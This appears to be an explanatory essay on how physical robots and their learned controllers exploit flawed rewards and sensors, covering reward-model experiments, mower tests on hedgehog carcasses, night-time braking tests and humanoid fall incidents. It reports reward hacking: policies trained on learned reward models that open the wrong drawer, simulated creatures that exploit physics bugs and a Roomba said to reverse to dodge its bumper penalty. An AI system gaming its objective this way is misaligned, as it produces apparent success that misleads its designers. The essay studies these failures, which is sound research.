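Learning on a physical robot is slower, and the robot often has to judge its own success. In *Learning Ball Acquisition on a Physical Robot*, Fidelman and Stone (2004) wanted an Aibo, Sony's robot dog, to learn to walk up to a ball and trap it under its chin for a robot soccer competition. An infrared sensor on the robot's chest gave a distinctive reading when the ball was under the chin, so the robot awarded itself 1 point for that reading and 0 otherwise.

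The learning program could change only four numbers: how far from the ball to start slowing down, how much to slow down, and how near and how directly ahead the ball had to be before the robot lowered its head. In each round it tried eight settings of these numbers 12 times each, then adjusted them in the direction that had scored better. After seven rounds, or 672 attempts in about three hours, the success rate had risen from roughly 36 to 64 percent. The robot also learned not to slow down at all. Its designers had wrongly believed that slowing down made a capture more reliable.

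Fidelman and Stone report no gaming, and their setup gave the robot little opportunity for it. Changing the four numbers could not make the robot seek out some other object that would trigger the chest sensor. After every attempt, the robot also turned around to knock away any ball still close to it, which kept it from scoring again with a ball it already had. They describe the sensor as reliable but report no comparison between its readings and a person's count. If the sensor sometimes registered captures that hadn't happened, an increase in those errors could have raised the measured success rate.

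A second physical robot comes closer to the toy because its objective was a statistic of its own sensor readings. Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2022), in *Human perception of intrinsically motivated autonomy in human-robot interaction*, worked with a Sphero BB8, a ball-shaped robot with a small head. They wanted a robot that people would find engaging to interact with. Its controller tried to increase *predictive information*, which measures how much the robot's past readings reveal about its future ones. In simplified form,

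*I*(*S*ₜ; *S*ₜ₋₁) = *H*(*S*ₜ) − *H*(*S*ₜ | *S*ₜ₋₁).

Here *S*ₜ is the reading at time *t*. *H*(*S*ₜ) is the uncertainty, in bits, about that reading, and *H*(*S*ₜ | *S*ₜ₋₁) is the uncertainty that remains once the previous reading is known.

Suppose a sensor reports only 0 or 1. If the robot stands still and the reading is always 0, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so the score is 0 − 0 = 0. If the reading changes completely at random, the previous value doesn't help predict the next, and the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If the robot rocks steadily so that the reading alternates, the two values are equally common, but each can be predicted from the one before, and the score is 1 − 0 = 1. The objective therefore rewards movement that is both varied and predictable. Unlike the toy, a robot with this objective can't maximise its score by producing one extreme reading.

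The choice of sensors shaped the behaviour. With only a rotation sensor, such a robot would be expected to spin one way and then the other at varying speeds. Adding an accelerometer would lead it to explore how spinning relates to rolling across the floor.

Twenty-four people interacted with the robot under this controller and under one that reacted to them but did not adapt. In questionnaires, they rated the adaptive version as warmer, a quality that includes friendliness and trustworthiness, and about equally competent. Scheunemann and colleagues gave the robot no task that it could neglect, so gaming is hard to define in their study. Their larger aim was to get people to keep interacting with the robot for longer, and they used the questionnaires as a proxy for this. They acknowledge that they have not yet shown whether finding a robot warm has that effect.

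### Learned reward models

Many robotics researchers now use a learned reward model instead of writing the objective by hand. The model takes camera images of the robot and an instruction such as "open the drawer", and returns a score. The images are sensor readings, and the model can score them incorrectly. In another approach, a language model writes the reward as computer code.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind robotics model, on recordings of physical robots. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that ended its attempt holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel, and 2 to a robot that pulled a drawer open as instructed. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that reward models can also give contradictory scores to the same movement when someone rephrases the instruction.

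Scoring mistakes matter more when a controller learns from the scores. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a policy on an assembly task using only scores from a general-purpose model. The scores rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task. The model had often reported success too early, and the policy learned to produce the situations that the model scored wrongly.

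Luo and colleagues studied a failure that is harder to notice than a robot never succeeding. They wanted a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A reward model called Robometer scored each attempt from eight images. They trained in simulation, where they could read every drawer's position directly and so didn't have to rely on Robometer's scores to tell whether an attempt had succeeded.

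Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2 percent of attempts, and in another 14.1 percent it pulled the upper drawer further open instead. Training on scores from Robometer, a reward model, raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the middle drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced the same pattern as Robometer.

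Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical arm, a Franka Research 3, without further training. Each row of this table covers 120 attempts:

| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on a reward | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-drawer failures rose from 10 attempts to 29 under Robometer. The gap between the two trained policies is 14.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25, so the effect on the physical arm is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

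Given a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure, Robometer would score the success higher about 85 percent of the time. That would pass an ordinary accuracy test, but most failures are attempts in which very little happens, and those are easy to recognise. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, the figure was only 54 percent, barely better than chance.

It might seem that training should still favour success, since Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues explain why both increased. For a controller that maximises its reward while staying close to its starting policy, each kind of outcome changes roughly as

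new share ∝ old share × *e*^(*r*/β),

where *r* is the outcome's score and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The other failures made up about 69 percent of attempts and, judging from the published averages, scored about 0.18. If β is 0.5, an arbitrary value chosen for illustration, and every attempt gets the average score for its outcome, the calculation is:

- success: 0.17 × *e*^1.28 ≈ 0.17 × 3.6 ≈ 0.61
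- wrong drawer: 0.14 × *e*^1.22 ≈ 0.14 × 3.4 ≈ 0.48
- other failures: 0.69 × *e*^0.36 ≈ 0.69 × 1.4 ≈ 0.97

Dividing each by their total of 2.06 gives about 30 percent successes, 23 percent wrong-drawer failures and 47 percent other failures. The shares of successes and wrong-drawer failures both grow because both score well above the average attempt, which got 0.32. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common even if they score lower than successes, because they only need to outscore the attempts they replace.

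The true success rate can also fall with stronger optimisation, as it did in Pan and colleagues' experiments. In separate tests, Luo and colleagues let a controller choose among 24 fixed movement patterns. In two runs, the controller concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and success declined.

Luo and colleagues also tested the explanation on a second simulated task, in which the arm had to stack a red cube and leave another one alone. They predicted from the untrained policy's attempts that training on Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell from 18 percent to zero in the other two. The rule matched the outcome in all nine studies, including the drawer experiments, and seven of those predictions were made before training.

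A designer can apply the same rule before training by having a person label a few hundred attempts and comparing the reward model's average scores. Luo and colleagues also tested a fix. After each simulated attempt, their program returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, redrew the images and scored them with Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then didn't show in the images and earned no reward. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of attempts. The fix needs a simulator that can move objects back, so it can't be used directly when a robot trains in a real kitchen.

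### Amusing stories and flawed simulators

Published stories give little indication of how often gaming happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020. Neither collection counts the experiments in which the controller did what its designer wanted. Sims's page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows footage of the cheating creatures under the heading of bloopers.

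However, selective reporting can also hide cases. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat such results as a nuisance, correct the scoring and move on, so most are never published. The flipped brick, for example, was mentioned in only part of one sentence. It isn't clear whether the published record overstates or understates how common gaming is.

The experiments that do report totals measure how often a controller exploits an existing weakness, not how often designers leave one. Five of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies led to worse results, but all nine were faulty by design. Luo and colleagues had a controller choose among fixed patterns in 20 runs, and wrong-object failures increased in 11 of them, but the researchers had deliberately put a tempting wrong object in the scene.

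A separate objection is that simulators contain loopholes that let simulated bodies move in ways no real robot could. Some of Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the simulator's arithmetic pushed them through the water. Lehman and colleagues also describe simulated soft robots that shrank to a few cells. The simulator then calculated their motion in coarser time steps, which let them sink slightly into the floor between steps. Each time, the simulator pushed them back out, and the resulting vibration moved them along.

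Krakovna and colleagues reply that the bug matters less than the designer's mistaken assumption, and that real systems also depend on such assumptions. A program that manages traffic, for example, might exploit a fault in the road network's routing software. This is convincing for machines that act through software, but less so for a robot that only pushes against a floor, since rounding errors don't make real floors return energy.

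Many of the cases don't depend on a bug. Tall objects also fall over in the real world, and falling moves them sideways. The Roomba reportedly drove backwards to avoid hitting things with its front bumper. The drawer experiment is the clearest evidence because the loophole was in the reward model's scoring, and the behaviour persisted when the controller was moved from simulation to a physical arm.

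A robot that learns only in the physical world is far less likely than a simulated search to find a rare behaviour that happens to score well, because it can make fewer attempts. The Aibo made 672 attempts in three hours, while Sims's program could test 30,000 creatures in 100 rounds. Robots that train in simulation first lose this protection. Luo and colleagues' policies had each gone through 5,040 simulated attempts before they controlled the real arm, and those trained on Robometer had already learned to open the wrong drawer.

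## Tests of fixed rules in machines on sale

Researchers have run robot mowers into dead hedgehogs and driven cars at pedestrian dummies, without access to the machines' programs or sensor readings. A car's automatic braking also follows a fixed rule that depends on sensor readings, though a car isn't a robot in the everyday sense.

### Mowers and dead hedgehogs

Hedgehog carers in several European countries suspected that robot mowers were causing a growing number of the cuts they treated. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) ran 18 mower models into dead hedgehogs to test the effects of a collision.

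Every model could detect a collision. Eight had a dedicated collision sensor, and the other ten monitored the current in their wheel motors, which rises when something blocks the way. Four of the 18 also had ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance from the echo of a sound pulse, and one had a camera. A mower that detects a collision changes direction. As a second safeguard, the blades should stop if something lifts the mower's body.

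The carcasses came from Danish rehabilitation centres and had no visible injuries. They ranged from juveniles under 200 grams to an adult of 1.1 kilograms. The researchers usually placed the carcass on a lawn 3 metres from the mower, so that the mower would reach full speed with its blades turning, and aimed the mower straight at it. Each model met four animals of different sizes in three positions: on its side with its back to the mower, on its side with its belly to the mower, and standing face on. That made 12 tests per model and 216 in all. The published counts add up as follows:

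| Outcome | Tests |
|---|---|
| Mower turned away before touching the carcass | 0 |
| Mower touched the carcass, then turned away | 107 |
| Mower drove onto the carcass without breaking the skin | 28 |
| Mower injured the carcass | 45 |
| Mower passed over a juvenile and left no visible injury | 36 |

The injuries ranged from small punctures to amputated legs and, in one case, a partial decapitation. The Honda Miimo HRM 3000 caused injuries in eight of the nine tests that counted towards its score, while the Gardena Sileno Life caused none in ten.

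Rasmussen and colleagues write that no mower detected a juvenile under 200 grams, but their counts don't quite fit this. Two models each turned away ten times, although only nine of each model's tests used larger animals, so each must have detected a juvenile at least once.

Thirteen of the models had no sensor that could detect a hedgehog before contact. When one of these nudged a carcass and turned away, its sensor and its rule both worked as designed. The other five are harder to diagnose because Rasmussen and colleagues recorded only what the mowers did. The hedgehog may have returned too weak an echo, or the mower may have received a usable signal that didn't meet its condition for turning.

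When a mower drove onto a carcass, its collision reading presumably stayed below the threshold. A small, soft animal resists a mower less than a tree does, so this looks like a misfire in which the designer assumed that anything worth avoiding would resist enough to trigger the sensor. The lift safeguard then sometimes prevented an injury. The Stiga Autoclip 530 SG, for example, drove onto the carcass in all nine of its counted tests but injured it in only two. Rasmussen and colleagues couldn't measure how sensitive each mower's lift sensor was, so they don't know why the safeguard failed in other cases.

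### From carcasses to a standard test

The researchers had chosen the carcasses' positions from what they knew of hedgehogs, which often curl up when they sense danger. To check this with live animals, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Facing Danger*, drove a mower without blades towards 50 hedgehogs, twice each, and stopped it half a metre away, or a metre away for the first ten animals. The hedgehogs ran away in 15 of the 100 tests and curled up in only one. In 43 they stood with their heads tucked in, but the experimenters had also positioned them this way at the start. Carcass tests therefore apply only to hedgehogs that stay put, as most of these did.

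The team used these results to choose six positions for a second round of collisions. *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) reports that round, which tested 19 models on carcasses weighing 250 to 600 grams. The team had invited manufacturers to contribute machines, but only STIHL and Husqvarna did. Most of the tests took place at Husqvarna's headquarters.

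One mower turned away from a hedgehog carcass without touching it. When the researchers repeated the test, the same model drove onto the carcass. They suspect that in the first test it had reacted to something larger in the background, such as their camera. The first test alone would have suggested that this mower could detect hedgehogs at a distance.

The newer models generally did less harm, but it isn't clear which features made the difference. In the 2021 study, mowers with fixed blades caused injuries in 27 of 50 tests, compared with 18 of 130 for mowers with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass. The blades may not explain this gap, because all 50 fixed-blade tests came from five models, which may have had other things in common. Rasmussen and colleagues allowed for differences between models in their later analysis and found no clear effect of blade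 type or any other feature. However, only two of their 19 models had fixed blades, so the analysis had little chance of detecting an effect of blade type.

They did find that the risk of injury rose with the animal's height up to about 7 centimetres and then fell. They therefore proposed a standard test with two sizes of dummy, one 7 centimetres high and the other at least 10. Each dummy would stand on a coconut mat and face the mower 60 times, 20 in each of three positions. A mower would fail if it caused a single injury, and would earn a "safe for hedgehogs" label only if it turned away on contact every time.

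A dangerous mower can pass a short test by luck. If trials are independent, a mower that injures one hedgehog in ten has about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting through ten trials without an injury, but only about a 0.2 percent chance (0.9⁶⁰) of getting through 60. The Gardena Sileno Life caused no injuries in ten tests, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out occasional injuries.

Rasmussen and colleagues were still developing the dummy when they published the proposal. They warned that an unrealistic dummy could lead manufacturers to change their mowers in ways that made the mowers worse for real hedgehogs.

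### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when it detects an imminent collision and the driver hasn't reacted. In many cars, the rule for pedestrians depends on software recognising a person in camera images.

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested this at night with three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that car insurers fund. Each car drove at 40 kilometres an hour towards an adult dummy that was crossing the road. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

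- black clothing
- black clothing with a reflective jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips, 3 centimetres wide, on the limbs and joints
- white clothing

Kidd and Spivey also varied the street lighting, using none, 10 lux (a unit of illumination) or 20 lux, the level the US government recommends for crosswalks. They ran up to three trials of each combination, but fewer if a car clearly wasn't responding or was reliably stopping.

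The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of 55 trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent of 59, and the Subaru Forester in one of 53. These rates depend on the mix of clothing and lighting, so the results for each combination are more informative. The next table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows how much the CR-V and the CX-5 slowed on average with low beams.

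| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The clearest comparison is between black clothing with and without reflective strips, because only the strips differed. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84 percent for the plain black outfit and not at all for the one with strips. Reflective material wasn't always harmful, since on an unlit road the Mazda slowed more for the reflective jacket than for plain black. The Honda didn't slow for any outfit on the unlit road, so its results there can't be used to compare clothing.

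Strips on the joints help human drivers because they trace the movement of a walking body, which people quickly recognise. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' software may have detected separate pieces rather than the complete human outline it needed, but IIHS says the cause is unclear.

The Mazda responded strongly to plain black clothing under the same street lights, and the strips could only send more light back, so too little light can't be the whole explanation. It seems more likely that the software misclassified a usable image than that glare from the strips spoiled the image, but nobody has published the readings that would settle this.

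The braking rule may also have contributed. All three cars had cameras and two also had radar, so at least one of the two that failed had both. Radar doesn't rely on visible light, so either that car's radar didn't pick out the dummy or its braking rule did not allow it to brake on the radar reading alone.

None of the four outfits matched the black shirt and blue trousers that dummies wear in IIHS's regular test. The outfit with strips also differed from real safety clothing, because road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright orange or yellow. Those colours might preserve the outline that black clothing hides, but Kidd and Spivey accept that their test doesn't show whether they do.

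### Real safety clothing, by day and by night

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, later tested clothing of the kind road workers wear. For AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), researchers dressed a dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that met the US standard for high-visibility clothing. Four cars approached it at 40 kilometres an hour. At night, with low beams and no street lighting, they avoided it this often:

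| Car | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The Accord braked in three of the five runs with ordinary clothing, though once too late, and in none with high-visibility clothing. This could be luck. If the car was going to brake in three of the ten runs whatever the dummy wore, the chance that all three would be runs with ordinary clothing is

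5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/12.

The result is more convincing alongside the CR-V, another Honda, which never slowed for either reflective outfit.

In daylight, the Accord avoided the dummy in all five runs with the same high-visibility clothing. The clothing was therefore a problem only in the dark, when headlights make the reflective parts much brighter than the rest. This fits Kidd and Spivey's suggestion about broken outlines, but glare could also explain it. A misaligned sensor is an unlikely cause, because dealers had calibrated the Accord's sensors before the tests.

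The Tesla failed in a different way. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, it warned the driver in all five runs but never applied its emergency brakes. After each warning, the test driver lifted off the accelerator, which slowed the electric car enough to avoid the dummy in three runs. In the other two, the car hit it at about 26 kilometres an hour. The car must have detected something ahead to give a warning, so the failure came later, in either the classification or the braking rule. AAA says the car didn't brake because it slowed enough without braking, but this doesn't explain the two collisions.

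Results like these can soon go out of date. When AAA ran the same night test in 2019 with earlier versions of these four cars, none braked in any of 16 runs. In 2025, the newer versions avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs when it wore ordinary clothing.

### What a good score leaves out

IIHS had given the CR-V an "advanced" rating for avoiding pedestrians at night, but the same model hit the dummy in most of Kidd and Spivey's trials. They warn that testing with dummies built to a fixed specification may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for those dummies. A car that responds well to a standard dummy may still miss people who look different. Kidd and Spivey recommend varying the dummy's clothing, which would make the test harder to pass without detecting people in general.

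All of these tests included an obstacle that the machine should have avoided, so none measured how often the machine reacts needlessly. A car that braked for every shadow would have passed, even though drivers complain about needless braking. A mower that turned away from every thick tuft of grass could earn the hedgehog label and leave half the lawn uncut. To count needless reactions, testers would have to include runs with nothing to avoid.

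A collision test doesn't measure how often collisions happen. Suppose one mower injures 80 percent of the hedgehogs it meets but runs only at midday and meets one a year. Another injures 10 percent but runs all night and meets 20 a year. The first injures an average of 0.8 hedgehogs a year and the second injures 2, although the second would do far better in a test. The encounter numbers are invented, and Rasmussen and colleagues say they can't estimate the real ones. They advise owners not to run mowers at night, when hedgehogs are most active, which reduces the risk without changing the mower's sensors or rules.

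Crash records provide some of the evidence that track tests of cars leave out. Earlier IIHS research found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Those figures cover pedestrians in all kinds of clothing, so they don't show how many of the remaining crashes involve people wearing reflective strips.

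## What owners, staff and bystanders have reported

Crash records cover many collisions in little detail. Eyewitness accounts have the opposite limitation, because each usually describes a single event.

### The Roomba that learned to reverse

The story of the Roomba that learned to drive backwards rests on one short post. *Specification Gaming Examples* cites a tweet by Custard Smingleigh as the original source and credits the Tumblr blog Butterfly in the Well for passing it on. The tweet's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to early November 2018. The list's column for videos and images is empty for the Roomba.

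The story now appears in many places, all of which trace back to the tweet. *Specification gaming examples in AI* says that its master list draws on earlier lists and on examples readers submit through a form, but it doesn't mention any checking. One reader praised the list "insofar as it's accurate".

The equipment could have done what Smingleigh described. iRobot (2015), which makes the Roomba, published a specification for controlling its 600 series from an external computer. The computer plugs into a port on the robot, reads its sensors and sets each wheel's speed, up to half a metre a second forwards or backwards. The specification lists left and right bump sensors and six light sensors that detect nearby obstacles, but no rear bump sensor. Smingleigh didn't name a model, so the details may have differed. *RoombaNet*, a project page hosted at MIT, describes a Roomba carrying a small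 Linux computer, which the builder used to control the robot with a neural network.

According to the specification, a Roomba's distance reading is positive when it moves forwards and negative when it moves backwards. If Smingleigh had calculated speed directly from that reading, reversing would have lost points, so the reward must have ignored direction, perhaps by accident.

Suppose the robot earned 1 point for each second at full speed, lost 5 points for each bumper hit, and ran into something every ten seconds whether it drove forwards or backwards. Driving forwards would earn 10 − 5 = 5 points every ten seconds, while driving backwards would earn 10 because those collisions wouldn't trigger the bumper. The learning program could discover this difference without any information about where the bumper was.

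Smingleigh's explanation may be wrong. An untrained network that sends each wheel a random speed will run both wheels backwards about a quarter of the time. An owner who saw this and knew that the bumper was at the front might assume that the robot had learned to reverse to avoid triggering it. The tweet could also be a joke or a simplified account of what happened. Someone could test the explanation by fitting a switch to the back of a Roomba, penalising hits on that too, and continuing the training. If Smingleigh is right, the robot should lose its preference for reversing.

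No published repeat of the experiment has come to light. Chuchro (2022), in *Simulating Coverage Path Planning with Roomba*, trained a simulated Roomba by reinforcement learning, but the robot could only turn or drive forward. The closest published case is Vamplew's Lego robot, which crept backwards along its track to avoid a curve. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* describes a looser parallel, in which an evolved controller drove its robot backwards because this stimulated the light sensors more sharply. The Roomba would instead have reversed to avoid a sensor reading.

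A Roomba that drove like this might back down a staircase as well as bump into furniture. In the specification's safe mode, the robot stops for a cliff when it is moving forward or reversing in a tight curve, but the specification does not list reversing in a straight line. Ten of the mowers in the hedgehog tests used the current in their wheel motors to detect collisions. The Roomba also reports this current, so Smingleigh could perhaps have penalised rear collisions without adding a sensor.

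### A vacuum that stopped in the sun

An owner's report about a much simpler machine is better evidence. In *my robot vacuum cleaner is afraid of sunshine* (2021), the owner of a £130 cleaner got a warning on his phone that the cliff sensor was "abnormal". He found the cleaner in a patch of sunlight, where pressing its button had no effect. When he nudged it into the shade, it started again but went wrong moments later. He saw this happen a few times.

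This was a crude experiment, since he changed the light and the cleaner's behaviour changed with it. The warning also identified the sensor involved. Sunlight contains infrared, which may have swamped the infrared that the cleaner's sensor emits, but the post includes no readings to confirm this. A loose connection could also explain a machine that restarts after a nudge. Drawing the curtains without touching the cleaner would distinguish between the two explanations.

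The owner adds that the cleaner will follow a shadow because it thinks the shadow is a wall. He could see it follow a shadow, but the reason is his guess. Jones (2020), who helped invent the Roomba, writes in *Don't Fear the Robot* that people make such guesses about it all the time. A basic version needs only two rules, one for driving forward and one for turning away when the bumper hits something, yet people credit it with intentions and intricate plans it doesn't have.

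### Warnings from staff

Developers can see faults that customers never will, but outsiders may be unable to check developers' reports. In 2021, Amazon announced Astro, a $999 home robot on wheels. At the time, Motherboard, Vice's technology section, published leaked documents and comments from people who had worked on the robot. One unnamed developer said that Astro would "almost certainly throw itself down a flight of stairs" if it got the chance. A second unnamed source also expected it to fall down stairs in customers' homes.

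Amazon spokesperson Kristy Schmidt called these descriptions "simply inaccurate". She said Astro had gone through tens of thousands of hours of testing with users before release, and that its safety system was designed to detect stairs and stop. A spokesperson gave the same statement to TechRadar, which published it in *Amazon says claims its Astro robot could be dangerous are 'inaccurate'*.

The developers and Amazon could both be right, because the developers were talking about the versions they had worked on and Amazon may have fixed the problem by the time it made its statement. The second source makes the first somewhat more credible, though colleagues on one project may have seen the same few falls or heard about them from each other. Neither source explained why Astro would fall. A weak sensor reading, a badly set threshold or an error in its map of the house might have caused it to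 miss the edge. Nothing in the reports suggests that Astro had any reason to seek out stairs, although "throw itself" makes the fall sound deliberate.

Amazon's testing figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the company didn't say how often Astro fell or how many test homes had stairs. Suppose Astro was tested for 30,000 hours and never fell. By a standard rule of thumb, if something doesn't happen in *N* hours, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about 3/*N* per hour, which here is one fall in 10,000 hours. An Astro active for two hours a day runs for 730 hours a year, so its chance of falling in a year could still be as high as 7 percent. If half of the testing took place in homes without stairs, only 15,000 hours count, and the figure for homes with stairs rises to about 14 percent.

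An afternoon of trials on a padded staircase would have been more informative than the developers' predictions or the total number of hours. Neither article reports such a test.

Futurism, a technology news site, reported an account from a former engineer at Figure AI, a US company that makes humanoid robots. He recalled that a robot suddenly malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a deep gash in the steel door. Other people can examine the gash, and its depth could indicate how hard the robot hit, but it doesn't show why the robot swung. The engineer has sued Figure AI, so both have an interest in the outcome.

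### The robot in the fountain

In July 2017, a security robot made by Knightscope ended up in a fountain at an office complex in Washington, DC. Photographs spread quickly, along with jokes that the robot had drowned itself. Knightscope said it had skidded on loose brick.

If Knightscope's robot skidded, its problem was different from the vacuum's, because the controller may have chosen a safe movement that the wheels failed to carry out. Wheel sensors might not reveal a skid, because they measure how far the wheels turn, which matches the distance travelled only while the tyres grip. According to iRobot's specification, the Roomba's wheel counters go up if something spins the wheels, even when the robot has been told to stand still. Knightscope's robot had different sensors, but any robot that estimates its position from its wheels has this weakness.

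The photographs are consistent with Knightscope's explanation, but they would look the same if the robot had failed to detect the steps or had the fountain in the wrong place on its map. The company was in the best position to know the cause, but it also had a reason to prefer an explanation involving the bricks. Loose bricks also would not explain why the robot was driving close enough to the water to skid in. No independent reconstruction of the accident has come to light.

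### The humanoid that struck a man's nose

The Unitree G1 is a Chinese humanoid robot that stands 1.32 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms, according to company figures reported in VnExpress' *China’s humanoid robot withstands martial arts kicks in viral ‘violence test’ video*. In February 2026, a video circulated of a G1 losing its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who seemed to be its operator tried to catch it, but the robot fell and thrashed its limbs, striking him in the nose. He later squatted on the ground with a nosebleed.

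The usual explanation comes from Eren Chen, who shared the video on 18 February. He wrote that Unitree's robots learn by reinforcement learning to "do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall", and that the robot kicked the man while trying to recover. Futurism reports that Chen claims to work for Booster Robotics, which also makes humanoid robots. If so, he probably understands such controllers, but he also works for a competitor. He doesn't claim to have seen Unitree's reward function. There is no known statement from Unitree about the incident, and no known independent analysis.

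Chen's explanation is plausible. Suppose a robot trains in simulation, in attempts that last ten seconds and start with it lying on the floor. It earns 1 point for each second it spends standing, minus a small charge for effort. It could get up in either of two ways:

- A slow recovery takes 6 seconds and costs 0.2 points in effort, so it earns 4 − 0.2 = 3.8.
- A violent one takes 2 seconds and costs 1 point in effort, so it earns 8 − 1 = 7.

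Training will favour the violent recovery. Suppose the designer subtracts 20 points for hitting a person, and the violent recovery hits a person close by three times in ten. Its average with someone there falls to 7 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, which is worse than the slow recovery if that never hits anyone. But the penalty only works if the simulation includes people. Without them, the robot is never penalised and still learns the violent recovery.

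The policy also needs a way to detect people. If its only inputs are the robot's tilt and joint positions, it can't distinguish a crowded floor from an empty one. Holding the robot down may make things worse. On an open floor, a hard leg swing rolls the robot over, its tilt reading changes, and it goes on to the next part of the movement. If someone is pinning its shoulder, the swing doesn't roll it over and the reading still indicates that it is on its back, so the policy may command another swing.

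Other explanations would fit the same video. Each would leave different traces in the robot's own records and need a different repair.

| What the controller may have been doing | What the records would contain | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get up | A switch to the getting-up policy after the fall | Retrain with people nearby, or make the robot wait for a command |
| Still trying to balance | The walking policy running while the robot lay flat | Switch that policy off after a fall |
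| Continuing its performance | Joint commands that match the planned routine | Cancel the routine after a fall |
| Responding to a faulty tilt sensor | Tilt readings that don't match the video | Replace or recalibrate the sensor |

The second possibility has some support from an earlier Unitree model, the H1. The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an entry in its AI incident database, describes an H1 that moved violently during a test and knocked over the computer controlling it. The entry attributes this to the robot's attempts to rebalance itself using badly tuned algorithms. VnExpress also mentions an H1 that swung uncontrollably while hanging from a crane. Balancing depends on pushing against the floor, so a robot in the air can't correct its tilt by stepping. Its kicks may set it swinging, which changes the tilt reading and triggers more kicks. This support is weak, however, because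 the OECD entry's summary is labelled as AI-written and says that the robot "attacked" an engineer, which is hard to reconcile with a failed attempt to balance.

Even if Chen is right, it isn't clear that the G1 was gaming its objective. If thrashing is an effective way for the robot to stand up, the objective rewarded standing but left out the safety of anyone nearby. If thrashing doesn't get it up, the robot failed at its objective too, and the problem is a policy that works badly in situations that weren't in its training. Testers could find out by tipping a G1 onto a mat beside a padded dummy, with the getting-up policy on in some trials and off in others. The closest thing to a repeat so far is Futurism's observation that G1 robots in other videos often, but not always, thrash after a fall.

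### The robot at the Beijing conference

A similar incident occurred in August 2026 at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that a humanoid robot fell onto its back during a demonstration and began moving its arms and legs violently. Several people tried to hold it down and seemed unable to switch it off quickly. NDTV wrote that the robot's remote control had "reportedly" failed. The broadcaster relied on a post on X that shared the video, and did not name the manufacturer or quote an engineer.

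A lost connection could explain why the operators struggled to stop the robot, but it doesn't explain the fall. Humanoid robots usually balance using a computer on board, because a robot that is tipping over can't wait for an operator to react. The result of losing the remote depends on the fallback action that the designer chose:

- If the robot cuts power to its motors, it collapses and lies still.
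- If it stands in place, it should stay upright.
- If it repeats the last command it received, it may walk into something and fall.

In the last case, a robot that is also set to get up by itself could thrash on the floor with no working remote to stop it. That would fit the report, but the fall might instead have come first and broken the connection, or a fault in the robot's computer might have caused both.

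Several viewers took the video as proof that the robot had no off switch. It might have had one on its back, its underside or another part of its body that nobody could reach without being kicked, but such a switch would have been little use to the people trying to hold the robot down.

Nobody has identified the robot in the Beijing case or its software, so the outward resemblance to the G1 case is not enough to show that the two had the same cause.

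### Kicks that a person chose

In June 2026, another video went viral, showing a robot in a clown wig spin round and kick a child in the stomach. Futurism says the robot was apparently a Unitree G1 and was remotely controlled. It cites the newspaper *Shanghai Daily* as reporting that the incident happened in Xinjiang, in north-western China, and that the child was not seriously hurt.

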